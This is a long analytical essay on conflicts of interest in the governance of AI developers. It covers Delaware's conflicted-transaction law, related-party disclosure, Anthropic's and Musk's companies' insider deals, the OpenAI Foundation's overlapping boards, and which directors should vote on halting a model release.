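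A finding that a director is independent in general therefore counts as evidence that she is disinterested in a particular deal. Nasdaq's rules would let a board call the hypothetical banker independent despite her bank's contract and her long friendship with the chief executive. If it did, a court would presume she could judge her friend's battery contract impartially, and a shareholder would need specific facts about the friendship to show otherwise.

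The same act, Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), made such facts harder to find by limiting the records that a shareholder can normally inspect before suing. Those records include board minutes, the papers directors received, three years of financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' ties. They don't include emails, which a shareholder can get only by meeting a much stricter test. A questionnaire is useful if it covers friendships and the director answers candidly. McCormick's findings about Tesla came from a trial with testimony and internal messages, a stage that a shareholder may never reach under the new rules.

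There is a reasonable case for the presumption. Before 2025, directors could follow careful advice and learn years later that a judge considered one committee member too close to the owner. Lawsuits cost money even when the company wins, and all shareholders bear that cost. Companies now know in advance what they have to do, but this certainty depends on trusting boards to judge their own members.

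Even when a deal qualifies for a safe harbour, shareholders can ask a court to stop it if it violates the company's charter, its bylaws, or an agreement between the company and a government authority. OpenAI Group could therefore not rely on section 144 to excuse a breach of the California memorandum. A company that wants stricter recusal rules than Delaware requires can make them binding by putting them in its charter or bylaws. Shareholders would find it harder to enforce a policy that the board can rewrite on its own.

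### The challenge in court

Opponents of the 2025 act soon challenged it under Delaware's constitution. During the debate over the bill, academics had objected that it would limit the powers of the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The test case was *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, in which a shareholder contested a deal between an energy company and its controlling owner.

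On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in an opinion by Justice Traynor (Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*). The court rejected the arguments that the safe harbours unlawfully took away the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction over fairness and that the act unlawfully eliminated claims shareholders already had when it passed (Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026).

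Delaware's amended law on conflicted transactions also applies to past deals, except in lawsuits pending on or before 17 February 2025 (Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025)). This matters for AI developers because many of their deals with insiders are older than the amendment. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025) advises boards to check whether old deals qualify, and notes that disinterested shareholders can ratify some of them now. Anthropic and OpenAI Group can use these provisions because both are Delaware companies.

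### What outsiders can see

A proper approval is more convincing if outsiders can check it. How much they can see depends mainly on the kind of organisation.

| | Private company | Charity | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look | Shareholders with a proper purpose, and investors whose contracts allow it | Anyone | Anyone |
| Where deals appear | Internal records and unpublished accounts | Schedule L of the Form 990 tax return | Prospectus, annual filings and published accounts |
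| Main threshold | None set for public reporting | More than $100,000 in a year, or a smaller single deal if it is large for the charity | More than $120,000 |
| Usual delay | Indefinite | Up to almost two years | Up to about 16 months |

A private company can keep its shareholders well informed about deals with insiders while disclosing nothing to the public. To pass a normal audit under American accounting rules, its financial statements must describe material dealings with related parties, including the amounts. But the company doesn't have to publish those statements.

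Charities disclose more about a narrower set of deals. Schedule L covers loans, grants and business with directors, senior officers, their relatives and companies in which these people own more than 35%. It also covers "excess benefit transactions", in which an insider gets more from the charity than they give. Federal law taxes the insider 25% of the excess, and 200% if they don't correct it. A price is presumed reasonable if people without a conflict approved it, used comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time. These conditions are close to the six steps above.

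Schedule L reveals little about OpenAI because it covers deals with the charity itself. A contract between OpenAI Group and a director's company would generally not appear in the OpenAI Foundation's schedule, even though the Foundation controls the Group. The return also comes late, since a charity with a filing extension can wait until November 2027 to report a contract it signed in January 2026.

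Listed companies face the broadest rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to report any deal above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, an owner of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. The report must name the person and give the size of the deal and of the person's interest. The company must also describe its policy for approving such deals and identify any that the policy didn't cover or for which the company didn't follow it. Nasdaq also requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions, even at controlled companies.

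The SEC's rule has two gaps that matter for AI developers. An insider's interest doesn't count as material if it comes only from being a director of the other company, from owning less than 10% of it together with other insiders, or from both. This exempts a 9% stake even if it is worth a billion dollars. The 5% test counts only voting shares, so a supplier with a large non-voting stake can fall outside it. The accounting rules are more flexible here because they cover anyone who can significantly influence the company's management.

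### Anthropic's prospectus

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders had to piece together its largest deals from its suppliers' documents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, found that Google's and Amazon's filings included their agreements with Anthropic only within larger totals. But SpaceX's prospectus described its smaller contract with Anthropic, which runs until May 2029 unless one side cancels it.

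The 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with the prospectus include five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. According to Rijo, they show that companies selling computing power to Anthropic are also lending it money and buying its shares. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

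A supplier that owns shares in its customer has mixed incentives, but it still gains from charging a high price. If Amazon owned 12% of Anthropic and charged it an extra $100 million for computing, Amazon would collect $100 million as a seller and lose $12 million as a shareholder. Anthropic's main protection is that Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so they have little say over who negotiates for Anthropic. For the same reason, they are not controlling owners under section 144, and Anthropic's board can approve their contracts like any others unless an Anthropic director or officer has a stake in the deal.

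The exhibits show outsiders how these deals are structured but not whether Anthropic got a good price. Anthropic blacked out the price per group of chips, Google's revenue targets, the capacity measures behind Amazon's funding and several prices for converting debt into shares. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Suppliers have reason to want the prices hidden, since other customers would use them to bargain. But without the blacked-out numbers, readers can't tell whether a shareholder is overcharging Anthropic, and they have to trust the directors and auditors who have seen them.

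The package also contains the agreements on directors' pay, executives' severance and matching employees' donations, and those governing the trust and the founders' company. As a private company, Anthropic didn't have to publish any of them.

### Musk's companies

Among frontier developers, insiders' deals overlap most at the companies Elon Musk runs. His AI company, xAI, has traded with Tesla, bought the social network X, taken money from both Tesla and SpaceX, and has since become part of SpaceX.

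| Date | Deal | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Tesla sold xAI large batteries and other goods and services, for about $198 million in the first year and $430 million in the second | Ran Tesla, controlled xAI |
| March 2025 | xAI bought X for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion | Controlled both |
| July 2025 | SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, according to press reports | Controlled both |
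| January 2026 | Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI | Ran Tesla, controlled xAI |
| February 2026 | SpaceX took over xAI for shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion | Controlled both |

The battery sales are the easiest of these deals to judge, because Tesla sells the same product to other customers and its auditors can compare the prices. As a listed company, Tesla has to report the totals.

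Tesla's investment in xAI is harder to judge. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, a shareholder proposed that the board authorise an investment. The non-binding vote was about 1.06 billion in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Two months later Tesla agreed to invest, on terms it described as consistent with those of other investors in the same funding round. Those terms give some reassurance about the price, because outsiders risking their own money had accepted it, but they are little help in judging whether a carmaker with its own AI projects should finance its chief executive's AI company. Just over two weeks after Tesla signed, SpaceX announced its takeover of xAI, which turned Tesla's stake into a small stake in SpaceX.

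In that takeover, the relative value of two private companies determined how the combined company was divided between their owners. At the announced figures, xAI's owners received 20%. If xAI had really been worth $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion and that 20% would have been worth $230 billion, a gain of $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's other owners. If xAI was worth more than $250 billion, its owners lost out. Musk was on both sides, so his gain or loss depended on which company he owned a larger share of. The other shareholders needed someone to bargain for them, but as private companies, SpaceX and xAI did not have to tell the public at the time whether anyone independent had done so.

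Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the directors in Delaware in June 2024. They argued that the board had let him build xAI as a competitor to Tesla and take employees and computing chips that Tesla needed. According to news reports that month, based on Nvidia emails, he had sent thousands of processors reserved for Tesla to X and xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. If that is right, Tesla lost little from the diversion. The shareholders' larger complaint is that Musk took a corporate opportunity that belonged to Tesla. They asked for him to give Tesla his stake in xAI, a remedy like the one in the Pepsi-Cola case. Because the suit was pending before 17 February 2025, the amended section 144 does not apply to it.

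Later disputes will probably fall under different rules, because SpaceX and Tesla both moved their registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the company before suing on its behalf, and Tesla set its threshold at 3%. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake is worth $30 billion. Small shareholders could combine their holdings, but few groups other than the largest fund managers could reach 3%. For most Tesla shareholders, public disclosure now matters more than the courts, because selling their shares is the only remedy they can use alone.

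### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI had not made its prospectus public by early December 2026. In June it announced a confidential filing, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). A confidential filing lets the SEC's staff review the document while the company keeps its finances private (Fox Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

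A first prospectus has to cover related-party transactions over roughly three years, so one based on OpenAI's 2026 accounts would go back to the start of 2024. It would also have to describe OpenAI's policy for approving these transactions, which has never been public. Altman's stake in Helion, about a third, is far above the 10% limit for the disclosure exemption. His stake in Reddit was below that limit, so OpenAI might not have to report its 2024 content deal with Reddit.

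### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is the first and last of the six steps, and the rules rest on the assumption that it makes people more careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested a version of that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another volunteer who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the cases where the adviser gained from a high guess, the guesser knew about that incentive.

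| Advisers' reward | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6.02 on average, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4.00, more than offsetting the extra $2.67 discount. Disclosing the conflict left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt that giving fair warning made it permissible. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern.

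The participants in the coin-guessing game had no lawyers, no second opinion and no way to punish a bad adviser, all of which directors can ask for. These differences seem to matter. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let people penalise their advisers, and disclosure then reduced the bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict altogether. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, so that they could truthfully report having none.

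*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, is probably the study closest to a meeting between directors and their chief executive. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A board can create these conditions by having its lawyer describe the chief executive's stake in the battery maker, discussing the deal after he has left, and waiting a week before voting.

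Most people who read a company's public reports can neither refuse a deal with an insider nor penalise anyone for it. Public reporting may have its main effect before publication, because an executive who knows that a stake will appear in next year's prospectus has a reason to sell it now or stay out of the deal.

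## Directors who serve both the nonprofit and the company it controls

Nine people sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. They owe loyalty to a charity with a public mission and to a company in which outsiders own about three-quarters of the shares, so they would have a conflict of duty even if none of them owned shares or ran a business that bought from OpenAI. If a chief executive owns part of a supplier, directors with no stake in the deal can decide without him. That is much harder when the Foundation deals with the Group, because a director who decides in place of a conflicted one usually has the same conflict.

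The California memorandum gives both organisations the same mission, but their directors have different duties. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public. The Group's directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security. This difference is fairly new. Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company's existing operating agreement put the mission above everything else, and that a public benefit corporation's directors would have no such duty unless its charter created one.

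### The rule in Weinberger v. UOP

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the main rule on shared directors in 1983, in *Weinberger v. UOP*. Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the other shareholders for $21 a share. Two men who sat on both companies' boards had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. They concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, but never showed the study to UOP's other directors. The court ruled that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's minority shareholders.

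Moscow's *The Representative Director Problem* quotes the court's central statement that there is "no dilution" of the duty of loyalty when someone sits on two boards, and that such a director must act "in light of what is best for both companies". The court recognised two ways to avoid that burden. The companies can set up an independent negotiating structure, or the shared directors can abstain from the matter completely. These are the only real options when the two companies are bargaining over price, as Signal and UOP were, because every extra dollar for UOP's shareholders would have come from Signal.

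A Delaware judge explained in *In re Trados* (2013) that a director who serves on two boards has no conflict if the two organisations' interests align, but has an inherent one if they diverge. Three directors of Trados, a translation software company, also owed duties to venture funds that held its preferred shares. They approved a $60 million sale that paid about $52 million to the preferred shareholders, most of the rest to managers and staff, and nothing to the ordinary shareholders. The judge found that the three had a conflict, but the board won because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

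By that test, OpenAI's shared directors have a conflict whenever giving money to the Foundation would leave less for the Group's other shareholders, but not when they choose an office or hire a finance chief.

### How far the rule applies to a nonprofit parent

The principle in *Weinberger*, a case about two businesses, should also apply to the Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation. Davis Polk's *A Dangerous Mix* (2018) describes people who sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary as "dual fiduciaries", who owe duties to each organisation.

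The Group has outside shareholders, so its directors can't simply do whatever helps the Foundation. If the Foundation owned all of the Group, the two duties would rarely clash, because Delaware lets directors run a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary for its parent's benefit.

The rule is harder to enforce on a charity's behalf. In *Weinberger*, the parent was the stronger side, and one of the subsidiary's minority shareholders sued. The Group's outside shareholders could also sue if the shared directors gave the Foundation too much, but the Foundation has no shareholders to sue if they gave it too little. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A director who mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore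 have more reason to favor the investors than the charity.

The meaning of "best for both" is also unclear when one side has a financial interest and the other has a mission. A court can compare $21 with $24, but it has no obvious way to compare $1 billion of profit with a study of AI's risks.

The Foundation appears to be a controlling owner under Delaware's 2025 law on conflicted deals, since it appoints the Group's whole board. Under that law, a committee of at least two disinterested Group directors could protect a deal between the Foundation and the Group from challenge. But if a court decided that a seat on the Foundation's board made a director interested, none of the nine could serve on that committee. The Group would then need a vote of its other shareholders or proof that the deal was fair.

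Moscow thinks courts are unrealistic about this, because shareholders expect the directors they appoint to represent them. He would let directors do so openly unless they injured the company or clearly treated its minority shareholders unfairly. His examples include Douglas Fraser, a union president who joined the board of the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler agreed to tell its shareholders that Fraser saw himself as the workers' representative. If courts took Moscow's view, OpenAI's shared directors could openly favour the Foundation in most matters. But Moscow would still have them withdraw from deals directly between the company and the shareholder they represent.

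### The Foundation-only directors

Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the Group's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The Foundation must also approve certain major changes at the Group, including a sale or a change to its stated mission. These powers are useful only if the Foundation's board is willing to use them against the Group's board. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports the view of Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, that near-identical boards significantly undermine the power to hire and fire.

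Under the memorandum, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not sit on the Group's board, though he can observe its meetings and receives its papers. The memorandum also required "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Zico Kolter has chaired the SSC throughout. The OpenAI Foundation put its two July 2026 recruits, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards, which left the second Foundation-only seat unfilled.

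Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for filling the seat. The Foundation says he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, the company it controls. In a discussion below his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he owns no OpenAI equity. The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also serve the company.

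Whether Christiano's appointment satisfies California's wording depends on what "current" means. It could mean someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025. Christiano was not a director in 2025, so he wouldn't count, and one of the existing shared directors had to leave the Group's board. OpenAI seems to have expected that, since its structure page says a second director will "transition" to serving only the Foundation. The word could also mean someone who was a director when the deadline arrived, which would include Christiano.

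The second reading is more convincing. The clause describes what had to be true within a year, and Christiano's appointment achieves its apparent purpose. Delaware's version avoids the problem because it only requires the Foundation's board to "have at least two directors", including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the Group's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, "but just barely", and says that two such directors out of 11 still leave the board "overwhelmingly conflicted".

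The second seat could matter in a close vote, however. Suppose the Group's nine directors split five to four over a deal that the losing four think betrays the mission. If Kolter and Christiano agree with the four, together they have six of the Foundation's 11 votes, enough to replace the other five. Before Christiano joined, the same alliance would have had only five votes out of ten. The result would have been the same if a shared director had given up their Group seat instead of Christiano joining. After a five-to-three vote at the Group, the three losers and the two Foundation-only directors would have had five votes out of ten. If the Group's present board splits six to three, Kolter and Christiano can't change the result.

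### What the company should provide to the Foundation

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Suppose the Foundation wants researchers and computing power to study the Group's models independently, at a cost to the Group of $500 million a year. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's original 26% stake would have fallen to about 22% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 was spent on new shares. At 22%, the Foundation would bear $110 million of the cost through its shareholding, and the other owners $390 million. A director loyal only to the Foundation should ask for the research if it is worth more than $110 million to the mission, while a director thinking about the Group's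 shareholders would want it to justify the full $500 million.

The Group could pay a dividend instead and let the Foundation buy its own research. Delaware courts don't usually treat an equal payment on every share as self-dealing, even when the parent is the one that wants the cash. But the Group would have to pay out almost $2.3 billion for the Foundation to receive $500 million.

The Foundation's board has the formal power to settle any dispute about support, but that power matters only if someone asks for support and someone else refuses. Directors who sit on both boards may never make a request that would be awkward for them at the Group's next meeting.

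Available evidence suggests that the Foundation has asked for little help, at least with supervising the company. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that it found no sign of staff working on supervision. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this commitment. The agreement on services is not public, so the Foundation may get more help than outsiders can see.

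The Foundation can also end up paying the Group's expenses. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses, according to Not For Private Gain, which raises the concern that the Foundation may be paying for things the Group would otherwise have bought. If the Foundation spends $100 million on such things, the Group's other owners gain about $78 million. The transfer is easy to miss because the grant can also be good charity.

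### Whether the Foundation should sell shares

The Foundation's 22% stake in the Group would be worth about $190 billion at the Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That month, the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that the Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule that private foundations must pay out 5% a year doesn't apply. Five per cent of the stake would be about $9.5 billion, and the Foundation would probably have to sell shares to spend that much.

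The Foundation has good charitable reasons to sell shares. Almost any adviser would tell a charity not to keep most of its wealth in one company, and the Foundation would lose $95 billion if the share price halved. Its mission may also be more urgent now than in ten years. It would keep control after selling ordinary shares, because that control comes from its Class N shares. The main reason to wait is that the shares may rise in value and pay for more charitable work later.

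The Group has its own reasons to want the Foundation to wait before selling shares. Suppose the Group goes public and investors are willing to buy $60 billion of shares at the offer price. If the Foundation sells $10 billion of its shares in the offering, the Group can raise only $50 billion unless it accepts a lower price. Buyers may also take a large sale by the controlling owner as a bad sign. A director who serves both can't get the best result for each, and may sincerely come to believe that waiting is good for the Foundation too.

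Once the Group is listed, insider-trading law will also restrict the Foundation's share sales when it has important information that isn't public. The shared directors will often have such information, and Kolter and Christiano may have it too, as observers on the Group's board. The Foundation could commit in advance to a sales schedule or hand the decisions to outside managers, but somebody would first have to decide how much to sell.

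A proposal to give shares to the US government raises the same conflict. OpenAI has reportedly suggested that AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't clarified whose shares it would use. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. The Foundation would bear about $9.5 billion of that cost if the Group issued new shares, but all of it if the Foundation gave up its own, in which case the other owners would benefit from any goodwill without contributing.

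The Foundation's board could give up control of the company by giving up the Class N shares. Investors might pay more for the company if no nonprofit controlled it. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but the same nine people would form a majority of both boards.

### The case for overlap and the case for separation

OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors learn about the company first-hand, while a separate nonprofit board would depend more on what managers chose to tell it. If two separate boards disagreed, staff and investors might not know which would prevail.

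This is a better argument for sharing some directors than for sharing nine out of 11. Kolter's position shows that a director can receive the Group's papers and attend its meetings without owing it any loyalty. Disagreement between the boards is also useful when the charity's interests differ from the Group's, because somebody has to argue for the charity.

Charities that control large companies are common in Europe. Eldar and Orberg cite the foundations behind Ikea, Carlsberg, Rolex and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board. But the foundation's board and the company's are not completely separate. In late 2025 the two boards disagreed over who should sit on the company's board. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair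 took over as the company's chair. An independent parent can thus replace a subsidiary's board, and may then choose some overlap to make sure the subsidiary follows its wishes.

American scholars of nonprofit law have mostly worried about the opposite outcome, in which the company prevails over the charity. Before the restructuring, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that OpenAI's businesses might subordinate the nonprofit's purpose to profit, and that some government authority needed to stay alert. Chan Loui and Horwitz responded to an earlier plan for the nonprofit to give up control in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, arguing that the nonprofit needed fair value for its assets and independence from OpenAI. Independence matters at least as much now that the nonprofit has kept control, since it has to supervise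 the company as well as make grants.

The memorandum's main remedy for the shared directors is annual training on their duties to each board, given by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training can help directors notice a conflict, but it doesn't settle which side they should favour when a gain for one is a loss for the other. The arrangement is also odd because an employee of the company teaches its directors their duties to the charity that controls it.

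Legal advice raises a similar problem. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. The nonprofit may still have had its own lawyers, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has separate counsel now. It also calls for OpenAI's annual report to describe occasions when directors' loyalties to the nonprofit and the company conflicted, and what the directors decided.

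The shared directors could keep handling ordinary business if Foundation-only directors, with their own lawyer and financial adviser, negotiated any transfer of money or shares between the two organisations. This would resemble the independent negotiating structure the court described in *Weinberger*. At present the job would fall to Kolter and Christiano, both AI specialists. A third Foundation-only director who had managed a large endowment would be better placed to decide when to sell part of the Foundation's $190 billion shareholding.

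## Who should vote on safety decisions

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the only two OpenAI Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board, both serve on the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. The committee's other members sit on both boards. Directors with conflicts of interest are harder to exclude from a release decision than from a deal between the Foundation and the company, because a release affects almost everyone with a tie to the company.

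### Why ordinary recusal fits badly

Recusal works when a decision gives only one or two directors a private interest. If a chief executive owns part of a battery maker, he can leave the room while the other directors compare its price with what other makers charge. The release of a major AI model can give many more directors an interest, because it changes the value of the whole company and affects competitors, customers and suppliers.

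Suppose a developer worth $850 billion considers delaying a new model by three months for more safety tests, which would cut its value by 2%, or $17 billion. Four of its directors have an interest in the decision:

- The first owns $20 million of the developer's shares and would lose $400,000.
- Another owns 1% of a bank that expects the model to save it $40 million a year. The delay would cost the bank $10 million and her $100,000.
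- A third owns 10% of a rival that would earn an extra $50 million during the delay, so he would gain $5 million.
- The last owns 10% of a firm that would make $3 million from the extra tests, so she would gain $300,000.

Barring only shareholders and customers from voting tilts the board's decision towards delay, while barring only rivals and testing firms tilts it towards release. Barring all four groups is even-handed, but on a board of people who know the industry, it may leave hardly anyone to vote.

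Delaware's conflict rules offer little help in deciding who should vote on safety decisions. They mainly cover transactions between a company and its insiders, and they don't treat an ordinary shareholding in a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a conflict when directors weigh profit against the public's interests. A model release also has no market price that an outside expert could check.

A shortage of eligible voters is also more dangerous for safety decisions. It would delay a battery contract, but it may let the company release a dangerous model. A recusal rule for safety decisions therefore has to specify what happens when the eligible directors can't reach a decision.

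### Three standards

A company can protect a safety vote by limiting who votes, limiting what voters may consider, moving the decision to a separate committee, or combining these methods.

| | Limit on voters | Limit on reasons | Separate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No vote for anyone with a stake, a competing or customer business, or a seat on the company's board | Everyone votes, but only the mission may count | A few directors decide, even if the rest of the board disagrees |
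| Closest example | OpenAI's 2019 rule, which covered only stakes | The provision on safety and security in OpenAI Group's charter | The SSC |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Directors' shareholdings and outside jobs | Evidence of each director's reasons | The committee's powers, members and decisions |
| Who could enforce it | If it is in the charter or bylaws, a company's shareholders or a charity's attorney general; otherwise only the board | The attorneys general and, in principle, the company's shareholders | The Foundation, through its contract with the company; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duties |
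| Main weakness | It may leave too few voters | Directors can hide or misjudge their own reasons | Its members may have the same conflicts as the board |

A rule on who may vote is the easiest to check, but a court may enforce it too late. Suppose nine directors vote five to four against halting a release, and two of the five should not have voted. A court could discard those two votes, making the result four to three in favour of halting. By then the model might have been on sale for a year, and if the developer had let people download it, no court could get it back. The board's lawyer, or someone else without a vote, needs to settle before the meeting who is eligible to vote.

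### Eleven directors and one vote

OpenAI lists 11 directors of the Foundation. Suppose they had to decide as a full board whether to halt a release. The table shows who could vote under different versions of the limit.

| Who may not vote | Who is left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and people who run a competitor or customer | Christiano, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman | 6 |
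| The same, but ordinary customers may vote | Those six, Vélez and Vince | 8 |
| Executives and people who run a competitor or customer, or invest in AI infrastructure | Christiano, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman | 5 |
| The same, and founders of firms that sell safety tests | Christiano, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman | 4 |
| Anyone on the company's board | Christiano, Kolter | 2 |
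| Anyone on the company's board, and founders of firms that sell safety tests | Christiano | 1 |

The case for exclusion is stronger for some of these directors than for others. Sam Altman runs the company whose product the board would be judging. Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run businesses that both buy from OpenAI and compete with it, so they could gain from either a release or a delay, depending on the model. The case against the two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, is weaker because a general release would reach thousands of business customers at once, and one model is unlikely to make much difference to a large bank. They should still sit out if their banks have been promised early access.

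Adebayo Ogunlesi passes the basic test because he doesn't run a customer or competitor. But before Christiano joined the board, *Not For Private Gain* counted six of the ten directors, including Ogunlesi, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The infrastructure firm he has led is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. He could reasonably vote on delaying one model but should sit out a decision to slow AI development for a year, because that might affect the fund.

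Kolter co-founded a firm that tests AI models, which matters most when the board decides whether to require more tests. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano will recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. He has no obvious financial reason to favour release or delay.

The remaining three, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, have weaker outside ties, but all sit on the company's board. Outsiders also can't fully determine which directors a ban on stakes would exclude while OpenAI keeps its directors' shareholdings private.

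Excluding directors from a vote can prevent the full board from acting. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of all directors must attend for a vote to be valid (a quorum), and a majority of those present must agree. The Foundation's quorum would be six of its 11 directors. If only six could vote and the other five stayed in the room, all 11 would count as present, so halting the release would take all six eligible votes. If the five left, four votes would be enough, but the board could not vote if any of the remaining six were absent.

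With only two eligible voters, the full board could never halt a release under the default rule. Four recused directors would have to attend to make a quorum, and the motion would then need four votes to pass. A nonprofit's charter can set a lower quorum. More simply, a Delaware board can give the decision to a small committee, which needs only a majority of its own members to attend.

The board would lose less safety expertise from the first exclusions than one might expect. Kolter and Christiano, its two AI safety specialists, would keep their votes, as would Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency. Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo know much more about building and selling software than most of the others, but they could brief the voters and leave before the vote.

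A two-person vote is much more fragile, because Kolter and Christiano could split one to one, or either could be ill in the week of a release. They also have similar professional backgrounds, so neither is well placed to catch a mistake that AI researchers tend to make.

### What the mission-only provision changes

OpenAI Group's charter limits what directors may consider in safety and security matters. Under paragraph 8 of the company's memorandum with the California Attorney General, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits or "any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee when they act in that role. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same commitment.

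The provision is possible because Delaware lets a company's charter change how its directors manage it. The provision lets directors with conflicts vote but restricts the reasons they may act on. For example, D'Angelo can vote on a release as long as he ignores its effect on his own company.

Directors can still weigh financial considerations that bear on the mission. A director might argue that a delay would cost OpenAI $17 billion that it could have spent on safety research, or that it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Both arguments are about benefiting humanity, and either could be right. The open letter Not For Private Gain (April 2025) pointed out that the argument about rivals depends on OpenAI being the better choice to build the technology. The letter questioned this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing to meet a release date.

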